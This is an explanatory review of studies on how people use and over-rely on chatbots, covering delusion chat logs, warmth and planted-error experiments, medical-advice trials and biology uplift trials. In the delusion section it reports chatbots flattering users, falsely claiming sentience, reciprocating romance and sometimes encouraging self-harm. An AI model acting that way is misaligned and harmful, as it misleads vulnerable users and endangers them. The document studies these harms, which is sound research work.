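*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (March 2026) analysed logs from 19 people. Some donors answered an advertised survey about psychological harm from chatbots. Others came through the Human Line Project, the support group that also collected written reports of delusions. Family members supplied some of the logs. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the collection can't show how often chatbot use leads to delusion.

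The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to code by hand. After reading samples, the team drew up 53 codes and refined them to 28, including one for users who expressed suicidal thoughts and one for chatbots that claimed or implied they were conscious. The team then had Google's AI model Gemini 3 Flash score each message from 0 to 10 on every code, given the three messages before it. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, and at least 9 for those about self-harm and violence.

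To check the AI's coding, the researchers labelled 560 messages without seeing its answers. Cohen's kappa between the AI and the majority of human coders averaged 0.57, and a similar measure of agreement among the humans averaged 0.61. Agreement varied widely between codes. Kappa between the AI and the humans was only 0.08, barely better than chance, on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

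Two researchers also read every message that the AI had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal (85%) but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent (62%). This removed false alarms but could not recover messages that the AI had missed.

Someone who has been through a delusion may remember that the chatbot flattered them, but not how often. In these logs, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Logs also preserve the order of events, such as who first expressed romantic interest, which the user may have forgotten. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

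Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages, but the order of messages does not establish cause. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, but people already attached to it may also have been more likely both to declare love and to keep talking.

The logs also show chatbots' exact replies to people in crisis, which those people may not remember word for word. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, 33.3% of cases in one place and 17% in another. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, so researchers could not have interviewed that person about the conversation.

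### Joining logs to a survey

A chat log can show that someone called ChatGPT their best friend, but not whether they meant it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, addressed this by linking people's conversations to their survey answers.

OpenAI compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users. Heavy users were those who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. AI classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as loneliness, pet names or requests for support. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. OpenAI also ran an 11-question pop-up survey and linked the 4,076 responses to the respondents' accounts.

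The combined analysis covered only about 400 people, because it required both a completed survey and a history that was more than 80% English. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend showed signs of loneliness, dependence and affection in a larger share of their conversations.

The researchers couldn't have learned from the survey alone whether "friend" was just a figure of speech, or from the logs alone whether the classifiers were detecting attachment or only a chatty style. If the answers and the conversations had been unrelated, at least one of the measures would probably have been wrong. Their agreement is evidence of construct validity, but not of harm, since someone may consider ChatGPT a friend and be better off for it. Researchers can also use linked data to find people who seem dependent in their conversations but deny it in the survey, and who would be especially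 useful to interview.

The logs also showed that emotional use was unevenly spread. Most heavy users almost never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would not show this small group.

Nobody read the conversations, so nobody could check the classifiers' labels. Phang and colleagues had tested the classifiers only on a small set of internal examples. In the delusion study, human readers rejected 38% of the AI's labels for violent messages, so unchecked labels could often be wrong, especially for rare behaviour.

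Classifiers can also make heavy users look more emotional than they are. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and one flag is enough to count a whole conversation, it wrongly counts about 39% of harmless 50-message conversations (1 − 0.99^50). Phang and colleagues reduced this risk in their analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use by having the classifiers judge each conversation as a whole.

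### Watched workers and self-selected users

People may behave differently when someone is watching. A nurse may follow procedures more carefully, and an office worker may use AI more in front of a researcher studying it. Long studies reduce this problem, because few people keep changing their behavior for an observer who visits two days a week for eight months. Being observed doesn't affect some findings, such as the speed of a clinic's internet connection, but it could easily inflate a count of how often staff check an AI's answers. Researchers can avoid the problem by using logs that people wrote before they knew of the study.

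A survey or interview linked to the logs can supply some of the missing information about people's lives offline. For some people in the delusion study, journalists had already investigated and confirmed the events described in the logs. But the researchers had no official diagnoses or records of people's mental health afterwards, so they could describe the conversations in far more detail than the harm.

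Heavy users may also have differed from other people before they started using the product. In one sample of ChatGPT conversations, most of the emotional signs that Phang and colleagues looked for were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in a separate trial, they found no clear evidence that voice makes people more emotional. They concluded that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice.

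Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with their earlier selves. Phang and colleagues tracked heavy users over three months and found that emotional signs mostly held steady or declined, though they increased in a small group. They could not tell whether the model or something else, such as a divorce, caused the increases. The declines are also hard to interpret, because people entered the heavy-user group on a day of unusually heavy use. If they were also unusually emotional that day, some decline was likely whatever the model did.

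### Who controls the records

OpenAI could link thousands of survey answers to conversations because it held the accounts. The delusion researchers had to advertise and rely on a support group, and obtained 19 usable sets of logs. A company with the larger records can decide which questions to study, which users to include and whether to publish the results. OpenAI did publish its classifiers' instructions, so other researchers can use them on conversations they obtain, but they would need the original conversations to check the original findings.

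Companies have good reasons not to share these, since users may have written about their health or their marriage. Companies also sometimes publish unflattering results. Google's researchers reported the rejected photographs and the queues in Thailand, and OpenAI's reported that very heavy users showed more signs of dependence. But outsiders can't tell what a company has chosen not to publish. A company's report that its product is harmful is therefore more convincing than its report that the product is safe, unless it committed in advance to publishing whatever it found.

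Donated chat logs let researchers study AI use without the companies' cooperation, but donors are self-selected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* calls on companies to share anonymised cases, including borderline ones as well as confirmed harms, with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. It also calls on them to publish the results of safety studies, whatever the findings. With only severe cases, researchers can see that a person talked to a chatbot about its consciousness before becoming delusional, but not how many others had similar conversations and came to no harm.

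## Laboratory experiments that change one thing about the AI

In a laboratory experiment, researchers change one feature of the AI, keep everything else the same, and randomize which version each participant uses or the order in which each participant uses the versions. The laboratory is often a web page that participants open at home, but the researchers still set the tasks and control what the AI does.

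Researchers call the deliberate change a manipulation. It is hard to change only one thing. If a company instructs a model to be friendlier, its answers may also become longer or less accurate, and people may be responding to those differences instead of the friendliness. Researchers can hold some features fixed, for example by giving both groups the same facts. They can balance others, such as question difficulty, by pairing each question equally often with each version.

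### One version each or every version

Each person uses one version of the AI in a between-subjects design and every version in a within-subjects design. A within-subjects design lets researchers compare each person's results across versions, so differences in skill between people matter much less and the study needs fewer participants. Its drawback is carry-over, in which one task affects how people do the next.

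Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, give the example of a study in which everyone solves problems first in silence and then with music. People may do better the second time because they have practised, or worse because they are tired, and a researcher could mistake either for an effect of the music. Researchers usually address this by counterbalancing, or varying the order across participants. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, but researchers can instead use a Latin square, a set of four orders in which each condition appears once in every position. The number of participants then only has to be a multiple of four (*Argus*, 2020).

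Counterbalancing works only if carry-over is the same in both orders. Suppose people catch 40% of an ordinary chatbot's errors and 50% when the chatbot displays a warning, and practice adds 10 percentage points to whichever condition comes second.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot with warning |
|---|---|---|
| People who start with the ordinary one | 40% | 60% |
| People who start with the warning | 50% | 50% |
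| Average | 45% | 55% |

The averages differ by 10 points, which is the true effect of the warning. But suppose the warning also leaves people suspicious for the rest of the session, so that those who see it first go on to catch 60% of the ordinary chatbot's errors. The average for the ordinary chatbot then rises to 50%, and the measured difference shrinks to 5 points, half the true effect.

Ho and Min point out that researchers can't verify in advance that carry-over is equal. They suggest a washout period, a gap long enough for the first condition to wear off. This works for a drug that leaves the blood in a day, but people will still remember after a short break that a chatbot misled them. Researchers can also compare only the first task each person did (40% against 50% in the example). This gives the right answer but turns the study into a between-subjects experiment with half the data.

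### A chatbot with a warmer manner

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, combined the two designs to study whether a chatbot's warmth affects how much people rely on it. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. They randomly assigned each person to a warm or a neutral chatbot for the whole session. Everyone saw three right answers and three wrong ones, with the wrong ones assigned to questions at random. For example, when the question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot named either the correct answer, a tigress from Champawat, or a wrong one, a mosquito.

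To keep the facts the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

Researchers usually check that participants noticed the manipulation. Here, people rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. The neutral chatbot already seemed fairly warm, so the experiment tested a modest difference. It also varied three things at once (praise, emojis and an invitation to continue), so it can't show which of them mattered.

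Warmth made no significant difference to whether people checked the answers or how many questions they got right. But it made people more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong. The odds of doing so roughly doubled (p = 0.030), although the data are compatible with anything from an 8% increase to nearly quadrupling.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth subconsciously nudges people to agree with a chatbot when it is wrong. Their evidence doesn't establish that the effect is specific to wrong answers or that it is subconscious. Warmth raised the odds of agreeing with right answers by almost as much (p = 0.057), so it may simply make people more agreeable. Across all answers, the increase was not significant (p = 0.077). They call the effect subconscious because only seven people mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot,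 but the others may have noticed it and not thought it worth writing down.

Pyae's survey found almost no relationship between trust in chatbots and self-reported checking. In this experiment, which recorded website visits, people with more trust were much less likely to visit ordinary websites to check an answer. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, when people who had checked would have just seen the chatbot get about half of its answers wrong. Checking may therefore have lowered trust, rather than trust reducing checking. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's manner but not people's trust, so the experiment can't show which came first.

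Checking was also strongly habitual. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The sample may not be typical, though, because most people who opened the study left when they learned they would have to install the extension.

Other researchers have changed the content of answers as well as their tone. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but source citations reduced their reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

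### Measuring overreliance with planted errors

Yazan and colleagues could count how often people accepted wrong answers because they had put the wrong answers there. In ordinary use, a researcher may not know which answers are wrong. When researchers plant the errors, they can calculate an overreliance rate:

overreliance rate = wrong AI outputs that people accepted / wrong AI outputs that people saw

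In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's advice to steer left or right in 56.6% of the trials where the advice was wrong (the overreliance rate) and in 75.3% of the trials where it was right. Researchers need both figures because someone who rejected all advice would have an overreliance rate of 0% but would lose the benefit of the good advice.

People can agree with an AI's wrong answer without relying on it, because they can make the same mistake on their own. Someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would appear to follow it half the time. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure called the switch fraction that avoids this problem. People answer first and then see the AI's advice, and researchers count how many change their answer to match it. But answering first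 makes people think about the problem before they see the advice, which they may not do at home.

Overreliance differs from trust, which is an attitude. Someone who distrusts a chatbot may still accept its answer to save time. Overreliance also differs from frequent use. A translator who consults a chatbot fifty times a day and corrects every mistake has an overreliance rate of zero. The rate is 100% for someone who asks a chatbot about medicines once a year and takes the wrong dose it recommends. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" for a long-term pattern of letting an AI replace one's own judgement.

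A chatbot's answer can also be partly right, and the user may keep only some of it. In a long piece of work, researchers therefore have to count the planted errors one by one.

### Signs of overreliance in 77 people

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, used this approach with 77 people recruited from two universities. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The researchers instructed the chatbot to include errors and defend them if challenged. For example, it recommended matches on the moon and changed the article's explanation of sneezing from flushing out particulates to flushing out cells.

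The researchers planted 11 errors in the article task and 20 in the travel task, and scored people by the share of these errors that remained in their final work. For the ranking, they compared each person's performance with and without the chatbot.

The travel score's denominator was all 20 planted errors, including any that a participant never saw. Someone who didn't ask about museum prices could not repeat a false price, so a low score might reflect light use of the chatbot instead of careful checking.

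Liu and colleagues recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses, and used software to find sequences that were associated with high or low scores. They identified five behavioural signs.

| Behaviour | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (travel) | Copied or pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Did so one to three times a minute, and sometimes edited the result |
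| Reading the task (article and travel) | Did not show this pattern | Began by reading the task page without the chatbot |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Returned to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |
| Editing (article) | Moved quickly between large blocks of text | Changed particular words and phrases |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its reply | Did not show this pattern |

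The last sign appeared in only nine people, but it shows why counting follow-up questions would be a poor way to measure checking. They raised their doubts with the same chatbot that had made the error, asking things like "But there is no air on the moon?", and then believed its reply. One said of a disagreement with the chatbot that "it convinced me."

These signs are correlations, because nobody assigned people to copy more or read less. Heavy copying and a high score also partly measure the same thing, since a pasted paragraph includes its errors. The researchers also encouraged reliance. They set time limits so that people would need the chatbot to finish, and warned that anyone who didn't use it and take the tasks seriously might be paid less. Some people may therefore have copied because they were rushed or because they were following instructions.

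The researchers had considered asking participants to think aloud, which might have helped explain the pauses. But in pilot tests, people working alone stopped talking, and people under supervision found the tasks more demanding.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues designed their experiment around what 12 regular AI users told them in interviews. The interviewees most readily described accepting AI work carelessly when they talked about programming, where researchers can also test objectively whether the result is correct. Several judged an AI's work by whether it appeared to run, and one looked closely at what the AI was doing only when something had gone wrong. The researchers therefore compared visible flaws with hidden ones. Some interviewees had become more careful after a visible failure, so the researchers also included a series of tasks to test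 whether the extra care lasted.

The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each completed six short tasks in the programming language Python with the help of a coding agent. They had to run an automatic check before handing in each piece of code. The researchers had warned them that it covered only basic functions. The agent's code came in three versions:

- Correct code, which passed the check.
- Code with a silent defect, which also passed.
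- Code with a visible failure, which failed the check and came with a comment exposing the problem.

Participants completed two rounds of three tasks, encountering each version once per round. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the versions and which set of tasks came first. Participants saw their results between rounds.

In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example might not reveal this error. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero.

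The researchers excluded one task with no usable result, which left 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). They handed in faulty code for the other 43, and for 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a consistent result from a separate experiment on 86 Python programmers. Assertions are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones only 49% of the time, but were similarly confident in both cases.

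### Feeling careful, acting carefully and catching the error

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they have been, measured by their ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as reading the code or running their own tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

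Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, which would have reassured a company that measured only behaviour. The researchers traced where these efforts failed.

| Step | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

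Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. The largest drop came at the second step. Many people reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its code without thinking about what might be wrong. In five tasks, people misread evidence of the defect that was on their screen.

In four of the 43 failures, people recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it. Excluding these four would lower the overreliance rate from 61% to 55%.

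Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had caught a defect. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but mainly for comparing the same person's work across tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Participants who generally gave high ratings were not more thorough than those who gave low ones. The researchers would probably have missed this within-person difference in a between-subjects experiment, where each person does only one task.

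Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Those who caught a defect also had to spend time fixing it, so the difference doesn't prove that slowing people down would help.

The researchers learned little from body sensors. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not reliably differ between caught and missed defects or between the three versions of the code. Smart glasses recorded where people looked. People who caught defects seemed to move their eyes less, but among the 16 who caught one defect and missed one, that difference disappeared or reversed.

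### After a visible failure

The researchers used the order of the tasks to study carry-over from one task to the next. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful and that one success may end this effect, though they call the evidence suggestive.

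This evidence is weaker than the gap between 50% and 9% suggests. Only one of the six possible orders of the three versions puts the visible failure first, a correct task second and the silent defect third, so the 11 tasks came from just six people. Some tasks were also much harder than others. Participants caught the refund defect in 75% of cases, but caught a defect that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable in only 8%. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they had only 11 or 12 attempts at each task from which to estimate it.

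The comparison also lacks a baseline. Participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, and an increase from 39% to 50% in 24 tasks could easily be luck. Most of the gap comes from the 1 in 11 (9%) figure, which should have been about 39% if extra care had simply worn off. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people unusually relaxed, or perhaps six people happened to perform poorly.

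The two groups add up to 13 successes in 35 tasks, but the paper reports an overall success rate of 40% for those tasks, which would be 14. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that one task doubles the group's success rate to 18%.

The improvement between rounds is also hard to interpret. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent. By then they had practised and seen their first-round results, which made one participant suspect "a trap in the questions." To separate the effect of practice from that of suspicion, the researchers would have needed a group that did both rounds without seeing any results.

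### Are planted errors like real ones?

Overreliance rates from such experiments may depend on the errors the researchers chose. If planted errors are more subtle than real ones, people will miss more than they would in real use. If planted errors are more frequent, people may become suspicious and miss fewer. For example, the coding agent's first version was wrong in four of six tasks, and few people would keep using such an agent.

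Research on other kinds of work suggests that people miss many more problems when problems are rare. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the images the radiologists saw showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 images in one sitting, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. In that sitting, the radiologists also knew they were in an experiment and had no patients waiting, so frequency may not explain the whole difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there.

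Studies of automated aids have had similar results. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people accepted a mock model's false alarms more often as the model became more accurate. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an earlier experiment in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable. People may therefore miss an even larger share of errors when an AI rarely makes them than they do in an experiment where errors are common.

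Researchers can make planted errors more realistic. Yazan and colleagues used wrong answers that a real model produced. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment on AI agents, varied where in a task the error appeared and gave each person one trial without an error, so that nobody could count on finding one. Planting errors at a realistic frequency takes much more of participants' time. If only one task in a hundred had contained a silent defect, Dissanayake and colleagues would have needed about 7,100 tasks, or roughly 900 hours of programming, to observe 71 defects.

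For most purposes, both groups in an experiment only need to face the same errors. If people miss more errors with a warm chatbot than with a neutral one, researchers can learn something about warmth even if both miss rates would be different at home. This assumes that the effect of warmth doesn't depend on how common errors are. Researchers can test that assumption by running the comparison twice, for example with errors in half of the answers and then in a tenth.

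## Trials that compare people with and without AI

A company that adds a chatbot to its health app needs to know whether customers will make better decisions with it than without it. To find out, researchers randomly give some people access to the AI and not others, set both groups the same tasks and compare the results. The experiments on warm chatbots and planted errors don't allow this comparison because everyone in them had an AI.

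Suppose a chatbot working alone gets 90% of health questions right, people who use it get 60% right, and similar people without it get 55% right. The chatbot improves people's scores by only 5 percentage points, which can't be determined from its own score or the score of the people using it. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates trials that compare people with and without AI from benchmarks.

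Researchers usually compare everyone who was offered the AI with everyone who wasn't, even if some people in the first group barely used it. Heavy users may be more enthusiastic or more confused than other people, so comparing only them with the control group would lose the benefit of random assignment. The trial therefore measures the effect of having access to the AI, which is also what a company or regulator can grant or withhold.

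### Choosing the control group

An AI's measured effect depends on what the control group has instead. In an invented example, people with a new chatbot make the right decision about an illness 50% of the time.

| What the control group has | Right decisions | What the new chatbot adds | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 15 points | Is it better than people's own judgement? |
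| Web search without AI | 44% | 6 points | Is it better than a search engine? |
| Their usual sources | 47% | 3 points | Would people gain by switching to it? |
| An older chatbot | 49% | 1 point | Is the new version an improvement? |

The company could truthfully advertise the 15-point gain over people with no help, although a customer who already has a phone and a sensible relative to ask would gain only 3 points. In a trial about dangerous knowledge, a control group with no other sources would make an AI look more dangerous than it is, because the result would attribute to the AI information that anyone can find in a library. A control group with an older model can make the AI look less dangerous than it is. If each of five new versions adds 3 points, none of them looks alarming, but together they add 15.

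A control group that uses its usual sources is the most realistic, but those sources now often include AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in. It cites Anthropic's use of "2023 level online resources" as a way to keep AI out of the control group. This approach suits a study of what AI as a whole has added to a would-be attacker's abilities, but works less well for a study of patients, who would otherwise use today's internet.

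People in the control group may also use a chatbot at home after the session. If a share *c* of them do so and benefit as much as the AI group, then:

measured effect = true effect × (1 − *c*)

If 30% of the control group secretly use AI, a true benefit of 10 points will appear to be only 7. This makes the AI look less useful than it is in a trial of medical advice, and safer than it is in a trial of dangerous skills.

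### Medical advice for 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a source of their choice. Participants had to imagine having the symptoms at home, say what might be wrong and choose a course of action, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital.

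When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the control group, most of whom used search engines, named the condition more than 40% of the time. Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory that conducted the trial, told the magazine that the control group's advantage was statistically meaningful.

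On their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off not using chatbots. The trial supports this for naming the condition, with the models and scenarios it tested. It shows only that the chatbots didn't help people choose what to do, which matters more to a patient's safety. Chatbots might still have helped people with no internet and no one to ask, but the trial had no control group under those conditions.

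The two measures also reveal different problems. In naming the condition, people with a chatbot scored about 60 points below the chatbot alone, so most of their errors came from the exchange between person and chatbot. In choosing an action, the gap was only about 12 points, because the chatbots alone were wrong in more than 40% of cases. Even with perfect communication, many people would have received bad advice about whether to go to hospital.

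### Where the diagnosis was lost

The researchers kept the conversations, so they could look for where mistakes arose. Some people left out important symptoms. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), about half of the mistakes appeared to come from what users did or didn't type. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not how often they came or exactly where they were, and the model suggested indigestion when the correct answer was gallstones.

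In other conversations, small differences in wording seemed to change the advice. Two people described the bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient. Two conversations don't prove that the word "suddenly" made the difference, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same message. The researchers could test this by sending the same message many times with and without that word.

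The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, interviewed Rebecca Payne, the trial's clinical lead, and reports that models often suggested the right condition during the chat but that the user no longer considered it by the end. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers write that people did not always notice or remember the right suggestion. It was often one of several, some good and some bad, and the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports that users struggled to tell them apart.

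Modest losses at each of these steps can add up to a large one. Suppose 70% of people give the chatbot enough information, the chatbot then names the right condition 90% of the time, and 55% of people who see it include it in their answer. Only about 35% (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.55) answer with the right condition, even though the chatbot is usually right when it has enough information. These percentages are invented, and the trial can't supply real ones because the researchers inspected only 30 conversations by hand, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026).

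People who know which symptoms matter may benefit more from using a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial that randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a model. Students with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The cases and task differed from those in the Oxford trial, so medical training may not explain all of the difference in results. Still, a company should not assume that a model that helps medical students will also help patients.

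The three models in the Oxford trial were among the best available in late 2024 but were old by the time the results appeared in February 2026. A newer chatbot might ask where the pain is before suggesting indigestion, which would address the first kind of loss without requiring anything more of the user. Comparable trials of 2026 models with members of the public are hard to find. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, and found that it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. That result is a good reason to worry about the product, but because the test used 60 written cases and no users, it can't show whether people make better or worse decisions with it than with a search engine.

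### Harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones

Researchers also use this kind of trial to study misuse. An uplift trial measures whether access to an AI makes people better at dangerous work than they would be with other tools. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so researchers give them harmless tasks that require some of the same skills. If AI helps beginners with the harmless tasks, it may also help them with the dangerous ones.

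The word "uplift" causes some confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that some organisations use it for any improvement in human performance and others only for help with harmful tasks, while OpenAI uses it for the difference between one model and the next. The word also implies a positive effect, although bad advice from an AI can make a beginner perform worse.

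Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. In the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no instructions beyond the goal of each task.

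The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. The control group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines. The other group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their filters for dangerous biology switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, so the groups differed in access to AI but not in training. The staff who assessed the finished samples did not know which group each sample came from.

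The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group (4 of 77) and 6.6% in the control group (5 of 76).

### Why "no significant difference" isn't "no effect"

The risk ratio divides the success rate with AI by the success rate without it, so 1 means no difference. Here it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting beginners' chances of success by about three quarters to AI making success more than two and a half times as likely. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

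The interval is so wide because almost everybody failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that 153 people would have been enough to detect. At the low success rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself, researchers would need about 320 people in each group.

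To show that an AI adds no important danger, researchers have to decide beforehand how large an effect would be important, and then find that the whole interval for the effect lies below that size. The interval for Hong and colleagues' main result extends up to 2.62, so it rules out a threefold increase but not a twofold one. Their summary that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is therefore a little too strong, unless "substantially" means nearly threefold.

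Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help somewhat:

- In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- An analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit happens to match that of the main result.)

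The 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 separate tasks would be, because anyone who completes the fifth step has also completed the first four. A few capable people in one group could therefore put it ahead on most steps. The researchers also chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The observed ratio for the three core tasks was 0.79, but the combined analysis gives an estimate of 1.32, based on the assumption that help with some tasks is evidence of help with others. That assumption is reasonable, but readers who doubt it have reason to give the estimate less weight. A modest benefit is still the most likely reading of the trial as a whole.

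This result, though uncertain, surprised experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right because the trial had only nine successes.

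### Skill, time and motive

A trial measures how much an AI helps the participants, given how they use it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain the failure. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and beginners have little chance of spotting such errors.

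*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit when beginners worked only at a computer. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the people using them, so AI can help people a great deal even when they leave much of its ability unused. However, only ten people answered most of the written questions, and they alternated between having AI and not having it instead of being assigned at random. The tasks also didn't test the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

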